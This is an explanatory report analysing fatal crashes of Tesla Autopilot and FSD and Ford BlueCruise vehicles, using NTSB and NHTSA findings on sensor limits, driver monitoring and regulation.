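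The software also had a fallback for objects outside its list. When the camera detected something in the car's path but could not classify it as a vehicle, the cruise control could still trigger emergency braking if the radar also detected the object. This rule was more cautious about unidentified objects than Uber's in Tempe, but it did not trigger braking if either sensor missed the object.

Radar was poorly suited to confirming a crossing truck. It measures speed along its line of sight, and a truck crossing at right angles has almost no speed along that line, so its reflection resembles that of a fixed object, such as a bridge or a sign. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, wrote in 2016 that the radar filtered out anything that looked like an overhead road sign, to avoid false braking. The NTSB does not establish whether this happened at Williston. If it did, a rule designed to prevent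 false braking discarded the radar's evidence, and training the system on more pictures of trucks would not have changed that rule.

### NHTSA's first Autopilot investigation

NHTSA opened a defect investigation on 28 June 2016 into Autopilot and emergency braking in Model S and Model X cars from model years 2014 to 2016. It closed the investigation on 19 January 2017. NTSB quotes NHTSA as finding no defect in design or performance, and no incident in which the systems "did not perform as designed".

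NHTSA tested a Model S on a track alongside a Mercedes C300. The Tesla's emergency braking avoided a crash in most of the rear-end tests, but neither car responded effectively to a vehicle that crossed its path or turned left in front of it. NHTSA also surveyed a dozen manufacturers and several suppliers, and none said that its emergency braking up to model year 2016 was meant for crossing traffic. In a research project that began in 2007, the agency had tried to develop braking tests for eight types of collision between vehicles, but it could not validate tests for the two types closest to the Williston crash.

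NHTSA thus judged the car against its own design and its competitors. By that standard, failing to handle even a foreseeable hazard cannot be a defect if the whole industry has left that hazard out. Crossing traffic was foreseeable, given the research cited by the NTSB that attributes 36 percent of all crashes to intersections. There was a reasonable case for applying this standard to emergency braking. Braking that prevents some collisions is better than none, and manufacturers might hesitate to offer it if regulators treated every type of crash it missed as a defect.

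That argument is weaker for Autopilot. Emergency braking adds protection for someone who is already driving, while Autopilot gives the driver less to do, which makes inattention more likely. NHTSA examined how drivers interacted with Autopilot but mostly held the driver responsible. According to Overdrive's *DOT report on fatal 2016 Tesla crash with tractor-trailer blames limitations* (2017), the agency concluded that Brown had relied too heavily on the assistance systems.

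### Delray Beach: the same failure with newer cameras

Just before dawn on 1 March 2019, Jeremy Banner, 50, was driving to work in a Tesla Model 3 on US Highway 441. He had set the cruise control to 69 mph in a 55 mph zone. A truck came out of a farm driveway on his right, slowed at the stop sign but did not stop completely, and began to cross the highway at about 11 mph. The car hit the trailer just behind its midpoint, lost its roof and coasted for another 512 metres. Banner died. These details come from the NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer*, issued in January 2020.

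By then Tesla had replaced Mobileye's system with its own vision software, and the Model 3 had eight cameras. Tesla told the NTSB that the software did not consistently detect and track the truck as an object or threat. Emergency braking required the vision system and the radar to agree, but their detections never matched. Tesla added that complex or unusual vehicle shapes could delay or prevent classification. It also said it had not designed the warning and braking functions to respond to crossing traffic or to prevent crashes at high speed.

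This account explains much of why a similar crash happened again. Tesla had changed the hardware, but emergency braking still had the same narrow task and still required matching detections from the camera and radar. The wording also implies that the cameras detected the truck at least some of the time. More training on trucks seen from the side might have made those detections consistent, but the car would still have needed a matching radar detection and a braking function designed for crossing traffic.

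The Delray Beach crash also casts doubt on Tesla's first public explanation of Williston, that neither Autopilot nor Brown had noticed the trailer's white side against a bright sky. At Delray Beach the sky was still mostly dark, and the trailer had reflective tape and amber side lights. In both crashes, the car hit the side of a truck. A bright background may have contributed in 2016, but it cannot explain both.

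Security video shows another car passing in front of the truck about 4 seconds before the crash, after which the truck started to cross. Banner's car was then about 123 metres away. The stopping formula gives a distance of about 97 metres at 69 mph on a dry road, so a driver who reacted within a second could have stopped. Slowing down would also have been enough. The truck was moving at 11 mph, so the rest of the trailer would have cleared the car's path less than 2 seconds after the moment of impact. Braking at roughly 0.5 to 0.6 *g*, after a one-second delay, would have delayed the car by that long. These estimates assume that the truck kept moving at the same speed. They support the NTSB's view that an attentive driver could have avoided the crash, and they show that a working detector would only have had to slow the car.

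After Williston, the NTSB had also recommended that all vehicles broadcast their position, speed and heading by radio, so that a car could receive warning of a crossing truck even if its camera missed it. A simulation study that the NTSB cites estimated that such equipment could prevent 19 to 35 percent of straight crossing-path crashes at intersections if both vehicles had it. NHTSA proposed a radio standard in 2017 but left out heavy trucks.

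### Mountain View: steering out of the lane

Walter Huang, a 38-year-old software engineer at Apple, was driving to work in a 2017 Tesla Model X on the morning of 23 March 2018. He was in the second lane from the left on US Highway 101, and the lane to his left was about to split off towards State Route 85. A paved triangle closed to traffic, called a gore, separates the diverging lanes. It is 192 metres long and ends at a concrete barrier with a crash attenuator in front of it, a steel cushion that collapses to slow a car.

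The timeline follows NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020).

| Seconds before impact | Distance to attenuator (metres) | Speed (mph) | Car's action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 6 | – | 64 to 66 | Follows another car about 25 metres ahead, with the cruise speed set to 75 mph |
| 5.9 | 171 | – | Turns the steering wheel 5.6 degrees to the left, towards the gore |
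| 3.9 | 114 | 61.9 | Is fully inside the gore, no longer detects a car ahead and starts to accelerate |
| 0 | 0 | 70.8 | Hits the attenuator without warning or braking |

The car detected no force from Huang's hands on the wheel after it began to steer left, and he did not brake. The acceleration increased the car's kinetic energy by about 31 percent. When the car began to accelerate, it needed about 81 metres to stop, by the same formula, and had 114 metres available, so an attentive driver would still have had room to stop inside the gore.

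The first failure was in lane following. The line between Huang's lane and the gore had faded along the first half of the gore, while the line on the gore's far side was clearer. Tesla's engineers suggested that Autosteer had briefly lost its prediction of the lane, followed the clearer line, or both. The sun was also close to the camera's direction of view, though the NTSB could not determine its effect. The NTSB blamed limitations in the vision software but could not establish exactly why the car turned.

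The software was designed to recognise lane markings, but it had no reliable way to tell which pair of lines enclosed a lane. The car ended up roughly in the middle of the gore, as it would have centred itself in a real lane. If the edges of the gore were straight, the gap between them widened from about 2 metres to more than 5 in the last 3.9 seconds, which ordinary lanes do not do. Three months later, Tesla released software that immediately alerted a driver whose hands were off the wheel if it detected unusual lane lines. The NTSB does not know whether this would have prevented the crash.

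The crash attenuator, by contrast, was not among the objects that the collision-avoidance system was built to detect. According to the NTSB, Tesla and most other manufacturers designed and tested these systems mainly for certain vehicle shapes. NHTSA's own tests used only vehicle targets, at speeds up to 45 mph. The European tests went up to 50 mph and included pedestrians and cyclists. The NTSB recommended that NHTSA add roadside safety hardware and vehicles seen from the side to its tests, which would give manufacturers a reason to design their systems to detect more kinds of objects.

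The object type missing from the training data was more dangerous because the cruise control accelerated to the set speed whenever it detected no vehicle ahead. It therefore treated a road with an unrecognised barrier as empty. The car that Huang had been following continued along the highway lane, and his Tesla sped up once it was no longer behind that car. Two months earlier, in Culver City, California, another Tesla on Autopilot had accelerated after the car ahead changed lanes, and hit a parked fire engine.

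### A known location and a broken cushion

Huang had seen Autopilot make this mistake before. On 19 March he wrote to a friend that it had almost made him hit the median that morning, at the split for State Route 85. The car's records show similar turns to the left that day and on 27 February, and Huang corrected the steering within 2 seconds each time. The records included no GPS positions, so the NTSB inferred the location from his daily routine. Although he evidently understood the danger at this spot, he did not react when the car turned left again on 23 March.

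Tesla tried 13 times between 14 March and the crash to send newer vision software to Huang's car, but the car's wireless connection was too poor. The update was meant to improve overall performance, and there is no evidence that it would have corrected this error.

Human drivers had also hit the barrier's attenuator, at least five times in the previous three years and once fatally. Eleven days before Huang's crash, a Toyota Prius hit it at more than 75 mph and crushed it. Insurance Journal (2019) reports that the Toyota's driver had no major injuries. The California Highway Patrol did not notify the state's transport department of the damage, and maintenance workers found it only on 20 March. They had not replaced the attenuator when Huang hit it three days later. The NTSB concluded that he would most likely have survived if the attenuator had been working.

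The NTSB removed Tesla from the investigation after the company released details of the Mountain View crash, according to The Truth About Cars' *NTSB Report Says Tesla Was Accelerating at Time of Fatal Mountain View* (2018). Investigators still needed Tesla's engineers to explain why the car might have turned.

### Hands on the wheel, eyes elsewhere

All three cars checked the driver's attention by measuring torque, the turning force that hands apply to the steering wheel. If the software detected none for long enough, it displayed a message and then sounded a chime. The NTSB considers torque a poor measure of attention, because driving depends on looking and a person can hold the wheel while looking elsewhere.

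At Williston, Autopilot was on for 37 minutes of a 41-minute trip. It detected Brown's hands on the wheel seven times, for 25 seconds in total. It displayed seven warnings, six of which led to a chime, but Brown always touched the wheel before the next stage. He could therefore satisfy the system almost indefinitely. Above 45 mph, Tesla's software allowed between one and five minutes without hands before the first message. The NTSB states that the weight of the hands is enough to register, but acknowledges in its Mountain View report that hands can rest on the wheel undetected, so the 25 seconds may be an underestimate. Investigators could not determine what had taken Brown's attention from the road.

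The more likely cause of Huang's distraction was a strategy game on his work phone. The game was open, and the phone was transmitting data at a rate typical of online play. According to the phone's logs, the game was also in use during his commute on each of the previous four days. The logs contain no record of whether he was holding the phone when the car left its lane. Autopilot had given him two visual warnings and one chime during the last 19 minutes, but none as the car entered the gore. When following another car on that road, Autopilot waited three minutes before giving its first warning.

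Tesla shortened the intervals before hands-off warnings after both crashes. At Delray Beach, the first warning would have come after about 25 seconds at Banner's speed. But he had switched on Autosteer only 9.9 seconds before the impact, and the car had detected no force on the wheel for 7.7 seconds. Even under the European rule that NTSB cited for comparison in 2017, the first warning would have come too late, after 15 seconds. Shorter intervals can discourage long periods of inattention, but they cannot catch a lapse of a few seconds. A camera that tracks the driver's eyes can respond sooner.

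The NTSB attributes the inattention in all three crashes at least partly to overreliance on automation. The evidence is strongest for Brown, who hardly touched the wheel for most of the trip. In Banner's case, the NTSB infers overreliance from his failure to react and from a period of less than 8 seconds in which the car did not detect his hands on the wheel. His wife described him as vigilant when he used Autopilot with her in the car. He may have become complacent on a road that he drove every day, but a moment of distraction would have produced the same data.

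### The argument over suitable roads

The NTSB gave two probable causes for each Florida crash: the truck driver's failure to give way, and the car driver's inattention due to overreliance on automation. Neither statement included Autopilot's failure to detect the truck. For Mountain View, the NTSB first cited Autopilot for steering the car into the gore because of system limitations, then Huang's failure to respond, which it attributed to overreliance and probable distraction by the game. The difference is understandable because Autopilot created the danger at Mountain View, whereas in Florida it missed a danger that was already there.

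The NTSB listed Autopilot's allowing the driver to disengage from driving as a contributing factor in all three crashes. For Delray Beach, it also cited Tesla's failure to limit the system to suitable conditions and NHTSA's lack of a method for checking whether manufacturers set such limits.

Tesla stated in its manual that Autosteer was for highways and limited-access roads, where traffic enters and leaves by ramps. Neither Florida road was limited-access, and the one at Delray Beach had 34 side roads and driveways within 5 miles. But drivers could switch Autopilot on wherever it detected adequate lane markings. The software already used maps and speed signs to cap the car's speed at 5 mph over the limit on roads without a central divider and at 90 mph on divided roads. Tesla therefore had much of the information it needed to restrict Autopilot by road type.

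Christopher Hart, a member of the NTSB's board, added in a concurring statement that the instructions were ambiguous, because the road at Williston was arguably a highway. He doubted that many owners read the manual, and thought the name "Autopilot" could lead them to believe they did not need to pay attention.

In 2017 the NTSB recommended that Tesla and five other manufacturers build in safeguards to confine such systems to the conditions they were designed for. The other five replied with plans that the NTSB found acceptable. Tesla sent no official response, but during the Mountain View investigation it argued that limits on the operational design domain do not apply to Level 2 systems, because "the driver determines the acceptable operating environment". The NTSB also quotes Tesla's claim that Autopilot is safe on divided and undivided roads as long as the driver stays attentive and ready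 to take over.

Tesla's argument follows from the division of duties at Level 2, and a restriction would also take assistance away from careful drivers. But the argument depends on drivers staying attentive despite automation complacency. It is weakest on roads with crossing traffic, where the driver had to detect vehicles that the car could not.

NHTSA declined to verify whether manufacturers restricted their systems. It said it would use its authority if it found a trend of safety defects or incidents in which a system did not perform as designed. In 2020, the NTSB called this approach misguided because it relied on waiting for problems to occur. The NTSB also criticised NHTSA's defect investigators for not thoroughly examining how drivers misused Autopilot, and asked NHTSA to evaluate whether the system posed an unreasonable risk.

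A restriction by road type would have kept Autopilot off in both Florida crashes. Brown and Banner would have had to steer, so they would probably have watched the road more, although emergency braking would still not have responded to the trucks. The restriction would not have helped Huang, because US 101 at Mountain View has the ramps and separated traffic that Tesla recommended. Tesla's on-screen notice warned owners not to use Autosteer where lane markings were faded or ambiguous, but an ordinary road map does not record the condition of the paint. The car itself would have had to detect when the markings were unreliable.

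## San Antonio and Philadelphia, 2024: Ford BlueCruise and stopped cars

In early 2024, two Ford Mustang Mach-Es hit stopped cars eight days apart, killing three people. Both were in the hands-free mode of BlueCruise, Ford's driver assistance system. BlueCruise already had two safeguards that the NTSB had wanted from Tesla and other manufacturers. Its hands-free mode worked only on approved, mapped highways, and a camera on the steering column tracked the driver's eyes.

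Both Fords were 2022 models travelling at more than 70 mph at night on dry roads. Neither the drivers nor the cars braked or steered away. The crashes are a useful test of the claim that missing data causes such deaths, because stopped cars are among the most common objects in any collection of road images.

### San Antonio

At 9:48 pm on 24 February 2024, a Ford Mach-E was heading east in the centre lane of Interstate 10 at 74.7 mph, where the limit was 70. It hit the back of a 1999 Honda CR-V that was stopped in the same lane. The Honda overturned, and its 56-year-old driver died. He had about four times the blood alcohol level at which Texas presumes a driver to be intoxicated, but the NTSB could not establish why he had stopped.

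The road was straight and lit, with a clear view of the Honda for the last 400 metres, or about 12 seconds at the Ford's speed. At least some of the Honda's rear lights were probably on. The driver of a Chevrolet ahead of the Ford saw the Honda late but changed lanes quickly and missed it.

It is not known whether or when the Ford's sensors detected the Honda, because the module that should have stored their output recorded nothing about the crash. Ford suggested that a sudden loss of power prevented the recording, but the car's hazard lights were flashing afterwards. Data from other modules show that automatic emergency braking was switched on but that the car never requested it.

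The 44-year-old Ford driver was following directions to a charging station on the central screen. In the last five seconds before the crash, he looked at the screen for about four seconds and at the road for one, in three glances of 0.4 seconds or less each. The car had alerted him to look at the road 29 seconds and 8 seconds before the crash. The NTSB calculated that he looked away from the road for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds.

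### Philadelphia

On 3 March, at 3:16 am, another Mach-E was travelling north on Interstate 95 through roadworks with a 45 mph limit. A Toyota Prius had broken down in the left lane, and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra had stopped behind it to help. A Hyundai Genesis ahead of the Ford swerved around the stopped cars. The Ford hit the Elantra at 72.4 mph and pushed it into the Prius. The crash killed both men, the Prius driver as he stood beside the Elantra and the Elantra's driver as he was getting out.

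This time the module worked, although it kept only the last two seconds of data. The table shows the combined camera and radar output. The software scored its confidence from 0 to 5, and emergency braking required a 5.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Vehicle reported ahead | Confidence | Car's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 to 1.8 | 71 | Moving, 71 metres ahead and to the right | 0 | None |
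| 1.6 to 0.6 | 70.7 to 71.5 | None | 0 | None |
| 0.4 | 71.7 | Stationary, 15 metres ahead | 0 | None |
| 0.2 | 72.0 | Stationary, 8 metres ahead | 0 | None |
| 0 | 72.3 | Stationary | 0 | Requests a collision warning |

The moving vehicle was probably the Genesis, which had already reached the centre lane. The Elantra was then about 64 metres from the Ford, but the software did not report it for another 1.6 seconds. The warning came too late to help, and the module does not show whether the driver saw or heard it.

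### Why software ignores stationary objects

As with a crossing truck, radar cannot use speed to tell a stopped car from a sign or a bridge, because all of them approach at the speed of the car carrying the radar.

Radar could distinguish the stopped car from the bridge by position, but most automotive radar measures angles coarsely. At 100 metres, a lane 3.6 metres wide spans only about 2 degrees, and a bridge 5 metres above the road is less than 3 degrees up. A small error can therefore make a roadside post or a bridge appear to be in the car's path.

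Harmless objects also far outnumber stopped cars on a motorway. Suppose a car passes 20 harmless objects per mile, and its software mistakes one in 100,000 for a stopped vehicle. It would then brake unnecessarily every 5,000 miles, or more than twice a year for many drivers. These numbers are illustrative, but they show why even a tiny error rate can be unacceptable. Designers therefore tend to discard radar returns from stationary objects unless the camera confirms them.

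Higher speeds make it harder to detect a stopped car in time. If a car like the Mach-E can brake at 1 *g* after a build-up of 0.2 seconds, as the NTSB assumed in its calculations, it needs about 25 metres to stop from 45 mph and 59 metres from 72 mph. At 72 mph, the software must therefore confirm the stopped car from more than twice as far away, where the car covers fewer pixels and the radar's angular errors matter more.

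### Why neither Ford braked

Both Fords were traveling faster than 65 mph, and above that speed Ford's adaptive cruise control did not slow for stationary vehicles. It would therefore have kept its speed even if the sensors had identified both stopped cars perfectly. Ford defined stationary vehicles as those the sensors had never registered as moving, so the limit did not apply to a car that braked to a halt in view of the sensors. Jacobs, in *Ford's hands-free BlueCruise under federal safety review following fatal crashes*, gives the threshold as 62 mph.

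According to the owner's manual, emergency braking could respond to vehicles ahead, moving or stationary, at any speed up to the car's maximum. But it needed high confidence from the camera and radar together. In Philadelphia the camera software never reported a threat, so the NTSB thinks the detection at 0.4 seconds came from the radar alone and probably wasn't enough to trigger braking. The system required high confidence to avoid false alarms, the same concern that had led Uber to suppress braking in its Tempe test car.

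That explanation covers only the last 0.4 seconds. By then, the requirement for high confidence made little difference, because full braking from 15 metres would have cut the impact speed by less than 10 mph. Two seconds before impact, the Ford needed about 58 metres to stop and had about 64. Emergency braking could have prevented the crash only if it had begun within about the next fifth of a second, when the software was still reporting the Genesis.

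The radar may have received the Elantra's reflection earlier and the software discarded it, or the Genesis may have blocked the view until it changed lanes. The recorded data don't show which happened, because the module recorded only one vehicle at a time, and only after the software had combined the sensors' readings. It is also unclear what the confidence score measured. The software gave the Genesis a score of 0 too, although it had evidently detected that car, so the score may have reflected the threat a vehicle posed rather than whether it was there.

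The camera's failure is harder to excuse. An image saved one second before impact measured only 120 by 160 pixels, but investigators could still make out the Elantra about 30 metres ahead and what appeared to be a person beside it. The NTSB does not explain why the software registered no threat. The car stood at a slight angle between two street lamps, with its central brake light off. The pedestrian detection function could not have helped because it worked only up to 50 mph.

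Ford told investigators that it would not expect current camera-and-radar systems to detect a stationary vehicle with enough confidence to brake in such conditions, listing high speed, darkness and manoeuvres by nearby vehicles among the difficulties. Owners had little chance of knowing about these limitations. Ford's manual warned about vehicles without tail lights at night, but did not mention that above 65 mph cruise control does not respond to stopped vehicles.

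### What more data could have changed

More pictures of stopped cars might have helped the camera, though they would not have changed the 65 mph rule. Road image sets contain many cars waiting at traffic lights, but far fewer standing in a live lane on an unlit stretch of motorway. With more examples of the latter, the software might have recognised the Elantra sooner, and a more reliable camera could have allowed Ford to relax its rules. Missing data on these conditions, rather than on stopped cars in general, may therefore explain part of the Philadelphia crash. Ford has not published its training data, so this is a guess.

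Safety tests at the time gave Ford little reason to make emergency braking work at higher speeds. The American programmes tested braking for a stopped vehicle at up to 25 mph and the European one at up to about 50 mph, and the Mach-E did well in all of them. In May 2024, NHTSA issued a rule that, in most cases from September 2029, requires new light vehicles to avoid hitting a stopped vehicle at speeds up to 62 mph, including at night on low beams. At speeds up to 90 mph, they must at least apply the brakes. NHTSA had concluded from its own research in 2020 that testing at higher speeds was practicable, which suggests that technical feasibility alone did not explain the limits in these Fords.

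Even partial braking could save lives. The NTSB estimated that if the Ford in San Antonio had begun braking 44 metres from the Honda, it would have hit the Honda at about 39 mph. According to a study the agency cites, the probability of serious or fatal injury in a rear-end collision is about 76 percent at 74 mph and below 1 percent at 39 mph. But the new rule sets no minimum speed reduction above 62 mph, so a manufacturer could comply with much weaker braking.

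### The camera that watched the driver

The Philadelphia driver, aged 23, was drunk. The NTSB estimated her blood alcohol at the time of the crash at 0.14 to 0.19 g/dL, about twice the level at which Pennsylvania presumes impairment. She had also used cannabis. A driver-facing camera image taken two seconds before impact shows her holding a dark rectangular object, probably a phone, at the top of the steering wheel.

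The monitoring software recorded her, with high confidence, as looking at the road throughout the last five seconds. It assigned her gaze to one of several fixed zones, such as the central screen, a side window or the windscreen, and counted only the windscreen as attentive. Investigators put another driver in the same position in a similar car and had him look at a phone held above the wheel. The software classified this as looking through the windscreen every time. It had no category for an object between the driver's eyes and the road, so it assigned his gaze to the nearest zone.

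In San Antonio the zones were right but the timing rule was too lenient. The software gave a warning after the driver looked away for five straight seconds, but a 0.2-second glance at the road restarted the count. It therefore rated the driver attentive while he spent four-fifths of his time looking at the screen. The European New Car Assessment Programme gives its top marks only to systems that also add up short glances away from the road. These systems must detect 10 seconds of looking away within any 30-second period, and only a two-second look at the road resets the count.

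A stricter rule would have detected this driver's habit of looking back at the screen, but it might not have changed his behaviour, because he had already received two warnings within 21 seconds and returned to the screen after each. The NTSB treats both drivers' disengagement as overreliance on the automation, though the Philadelphia driver had been drinking and would have been dangerous in any car.

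### Probable causes and recommendations

The NTSB determined that the probable cause of the San Antonio crash was the driver's failure to respond because of distraction, probably by the navigation screen. It attributed the distraction to overreliance on BlueCruise. It listed the system's inability to detect and respond to the Honda and the Honda's position in the lane as contributing factors.

The NTSB attributed the Philadelphia crash to the driver's alcohol impairment, possibly worsened by cannabis, and her probable distraction by a phone. The contributing factors were her speed, about 27 mph over the limit, and Ford's failure to integrate speed control properly with BlueCruise. The NTSB did not list the missed detection as a cause or contributing factor, even though investigators had far better evidence of it than in San Antonio.

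An optional function reads speed limits and adjusts the cruise control. Drivers could leave it off or set it to allow up to 20 mph above the limit. The NTSB inferred that it was off in Philadelphia because the car was travelling at 71 mph, more than 20 mph above the 45 mph limit. This assumes the camera had read the roadworks signs. The car's map still gave the limit as 55 mph, and with that limit the function would have allowed 75 mph. With the correct limit, it would have held the car to 65 mph, the speed above which cruise control ignores stopped vehicles.

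The agency recommended that Ford:

- keep emergency braking on whenever BlueCruise is in use, and set tighter limits on speeding
- make its driver monitoring add up short glances, recognise a phone in the line of sight and warn sooner

Neither driver had switched emergency braking off, so that change would not have prevented the crashes. The NTSB asked NHTSA to require better driver monitoring, records of the automation's status and automatic crash reports to the manufacturer. The NTSB also repeated an earlier call for all new cars to detect drunk drivers. Congress had ordered NHTSA to issue a rule on this by November 2024, but the agency missed the deadline.

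In the recommendation most relevant to the missed detections, the NTSB asked the Department of Transportation for guidelines that set maximum speeds for driver assistance according to what the whole system can handle. BlueCruise allowed 80 mph hands-free and 113 mph with hands on the wheel, far above the speeds at which anyone had tested its emergency braking. A lower cap would let the car stop within the range where its sensors are reliable, without requiring better recognition. In letters dated 14 April, the NTSB (2026) asked the two agencies and Ford to reply within 90 days.

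### Ford's defence

Ford does not claim that BlueCruise can drive without supervision. It told regulators that its safeguards had worked as designed and that most incidents resulted from inattention or misuse, as Jacobs reports. It also says the system is safer than unassisted driving if drivers pay attention, and cites more than half a billion miles of use, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Hands-Free Driving Systems Confuse Drivers, but Carmakers Push for More*. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, however, concluded from its crash comparison of other manufacturers' cars that Level 2 systems are mainly convenience features.

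Ford's condition leaves out automation complacency, which the company had evidence of before the launch. The Wall Street Journal reported that Ford's research in 2018 and 2019 found that some drivers stopped watching the road or did not respond to warnings to take over. Ford replied that it had since improved the displays and warnings and had found no sign of confusion among customers.

The mileage figure is also weak evidence without a reliable count of crashes on comparable roads. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, when the driver posted about it on an owners' forum, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later, when the NTSB asked about it. The cars sent data to Ford, but not whether the airbags had deployed.

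NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of BlueCruise after the two crashes and later upgraded it to an engineering analysis, the stage that can lead to a recall. The upgrade notice listed 32 crashes and 2,004 other reports involving cars with BlueCruise and comparable Fords. Most were evidently not frontal collisions like these two, since NHTSA (2025) told Ford that June that it knew of four, two of them fatal. NHTSA also identified poor lighting and false detections of distant stationary objects as limitations of the system, according to IoT World Today's *NHTSA Expands Investigation Into Ford's BlueCruise Hands-Free Tech*.

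### Teslas and emergency vehicles

Teslas had been hitting stationary vehicles for years, often ones much easier to see than an Elantra in the dark. In August 2021, NHTSA opened an investigation after 11 crashes in which Teslas using Autopilot or cruise control struck vehicles at emergency scenes. Most of the crashes happened after dark, at scenes marked by flashing lights, flares or cones.

By June 2022, the agency had examined 16 such crashes. In most of them the collision warning had sounded just before impact, and in about half emergency braking had intervened. On average, Autopilot disengaged less than a second before impact. In the crashes with video, a driver could have seen the scene about eight seconds before impact. The cars therefore often detected the obstacle, but too late for the brakes or the driver to do much.

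In December 2023, Tesla recalled about 2 million cars, nearly all those it had sold in the United States with Autopilot. The remedy was a software update that added more prominent warnings and stricter checks on the driver's attention, but was not meant to improve the detection of stationary vehicles. NHTSA closed the original investigation in April 2024 and opened another into whether the remedy was adequate, partly because cars with the update had continued to crash.

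In September 2026, federal regulators also began investigating Comma.ai, which does not build cars but sells a device that owners can add to many ordinary cars to control steering and speed. The following month, a vehicle collided with a patrol car in Fairfield, California. It was not confirmed whether any driver assistance was on, so the crash cannot yet count as another example.

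## Rimrock, 2023: Tesla Full Self-Driving in sun glare

On 28 November 2023, a 2021 Tesla Model Y struck and killed 71-year-old Johna Story on Interstate 17 near Rimrock, Arizona, about 100 miles north of Phoenix. Cars had already crashed there in blinding sun glare, and she had got out of her vehicle to help direct traffic around them. Transport Topics' *Tesla settles lawsuit tied to fatal 2023 FSD crash in Arizona* calls hers the first known pedestrian death linked to Tesla's automation.

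The car had Full Self-Driving (FSD), which Tesla sells as more capable than Autopilot and able to handle city streets and junctions as well as motorways. FSD is still Level 2 driver assistance.

Carscoops describes video from the Tesla that Bloomberg obtained. Direct sunlight on the horizon makes the road ahead impossible to see, but the video also shows a car slowing down in the right-hand lane, several vehicles stopped on the right shoulder, and a bystander waving at the traffic. The Tesla veered left, then back towards the road, and hit a parked Toyota 4Runner and Story. The Tesla's driver told police that cars had stopped in front of him and that he saw them too late to avoid them.

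### What remains undisclosed

There is no public second-by-second timeline of this crash like those for Tempe and Philadelphia. Press accounts give the car's speed only as "high".

Carscoops points out that the police report does not mention FSD or any other automation. The evidence that FSD was on comes from Tesla's crash report to NHTSA, which the agency cites in *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024). Such reports cover automation engaged at any point in the 30 seconds before the crash, so this one does not show whether the software or the driver was steering when the car veered. If the software was steering, it had detected something, though very late.

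NHTSA does not give the software version either, but the Rimrock car probably had version 11 of what Tesla then called FSD Beta. Most customers had that version at the time, and it still relied on hand-written planning code. Version 12, which uses a single network to turn camera images into driving commands, did not reach customers widely until 2024.

In *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (2024), a letter to Tesla, NHTSA asked for the version, the impact speed and the number of visibility alerts in each crash under investigation. The public cannot read most of the answers. Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* reports that nearly all of the 55 documents in the agency's file were either completely redacted or contained Tesla's requests for redaction.

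### Detecting that the camera cannot see

When the sun shines into a camera, some pixels reach their maximum value, and that part of the image turns white whatever is behind it. Light scattered by the lens and windscreen reduces contrast in the rest of the image. Fog and dust scatter light before it reaches the camera, which hides distant objects first. Every driving system already has pedestrians and parked cars as object types, so adding a type would not have helped at Rimrock, and more pictures of pedestrians in good light would have helped little.

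If a detector finds no outline of a person in an image obscured by sun glare, it reports no person. The planning software then receives the same result as it would for an empty road, so the car keeps its speed. To prevent this, the car needs a separate check of whether the image is clear enough to rely on.

A degradation detection system makes that judgement by scoring how badly the view is impaired and comparing the score with a threshold. If the score exceeds the threshold, the car can warn the driver, slow down or hand over control. Tesla has not published its design, but NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) names two versions, "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and "Vision Failsafe Ranker". For each, the agency asked for the training data, the classification threshold and the numbers of correct and false detections, which implies that Tesla trained both on examples.

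Engineers could detect some glare without training data, for example by counting white pixels. But oncoming headlights and a bright sky also produce white pixels while the road remains visible. A trained model needs examples of both harmless brightness and blinding glare, at many levels of severity, to tell them apart. Labeling these examples is hard because a person looking at a whited-out image may not know that it hides a car. Frames from a few seconds later, or readings from another sensor, can reveal what the camera missed.

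If missing data contributed to Story's death, the training data therefore probably lacked enough bad images labelled as such. Glare itself may have been familiar, since Tesla's cars drive into low sun every day. A system that flags only unusual images, as out-of-distribution detection aims to do, could accept familiar glare even when it hides the whole road.

Setting the threshold means trading false alarms against misses. If it is too sensitive, drivers get warnings every sunny evening and learn to ignore them. NHTSA asked Tesla what it had changed since April 2023 to reduce false detections of poor visibility and the unnecessary braking they cause, and whether those changes had increased misses.

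Even a correct warning does little good if it comes late. A car at 70 mph needs about 68 metres to brake on a dry road, by the stopping formula given earlier, and it travels another 94 metres if the driver takes three seconds to look up and react. The warning would therefore have to come more than five seconds before the car reached the obstacle. The driver would also have to take over in the same glare that had impaired the camera's view.

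Slowing down depends less on the driver. If glare hides everything beyond 50 metres, a car with a one-second reaction time can stop within the visible distance only if it is travelling at about 46 mph or less. The blog post *NHTSA’s investigation into Tesla “full self-driving” has link to Arizona* says that both people and software must slow down when they cannot see. Slowing suddenly on a motorway is also dangerous because the drivers behind may be dazzled too, so the car would have to recognise the problem early enough to slow gradually.

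### What removing radar changed

Tesla began moving from cameras and radar to cameras alone in mid-2021, and introduced its degradation detection system as part of that change. It built some 2021 Model Ys with radar and others without it. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* reports that Tesla also switched off the radar in older cars, so the difference probably did not matter at Rimrock.

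Sun glare does not affect radar, and fog and dust affect it much less than they affect a camera. A car with both sensors can therefore still measure the distance to a vehicle ahead when the camera image is poor. It can also check one sensor against the other. For example, if the radar tracks a moving car that the camera does not detect, something may be wrong with the image. Without radar, the software has to judge the quality of the image mainly from the image itself. Other cameras can help, but those facing forward also point toward the sun.

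Radar might still not have saved Story. She and the parked Toyota were probably stationary or nearly so, and software often discards radar returns from stationary objects. The Teslas that crashed at Williston, Mountain View and Delray Beach all had radar. Radar might have helped more in crashes where FSD lost track of a moving vehicle ahead. Carscoops suggests that lidar could have alerted the Rimrock driver to the stopped vehicles. Lidar supplies its own light and measures shape more finely than radar, though fog and dust scatter its pulses too.

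Elon Musk defended removing radar by saying that it "reduced SNR", the signal-to-noise ratio, once Tesla's vision software became good enough. A second sensor does add its own errors, and designers must decide which sensor to trust when the two disagree. At Delray Beach, the car failed to brake partly because Tesla required the camera and radar to agree. But a different rule for combining the sensors could address that problem while keeping the radar.

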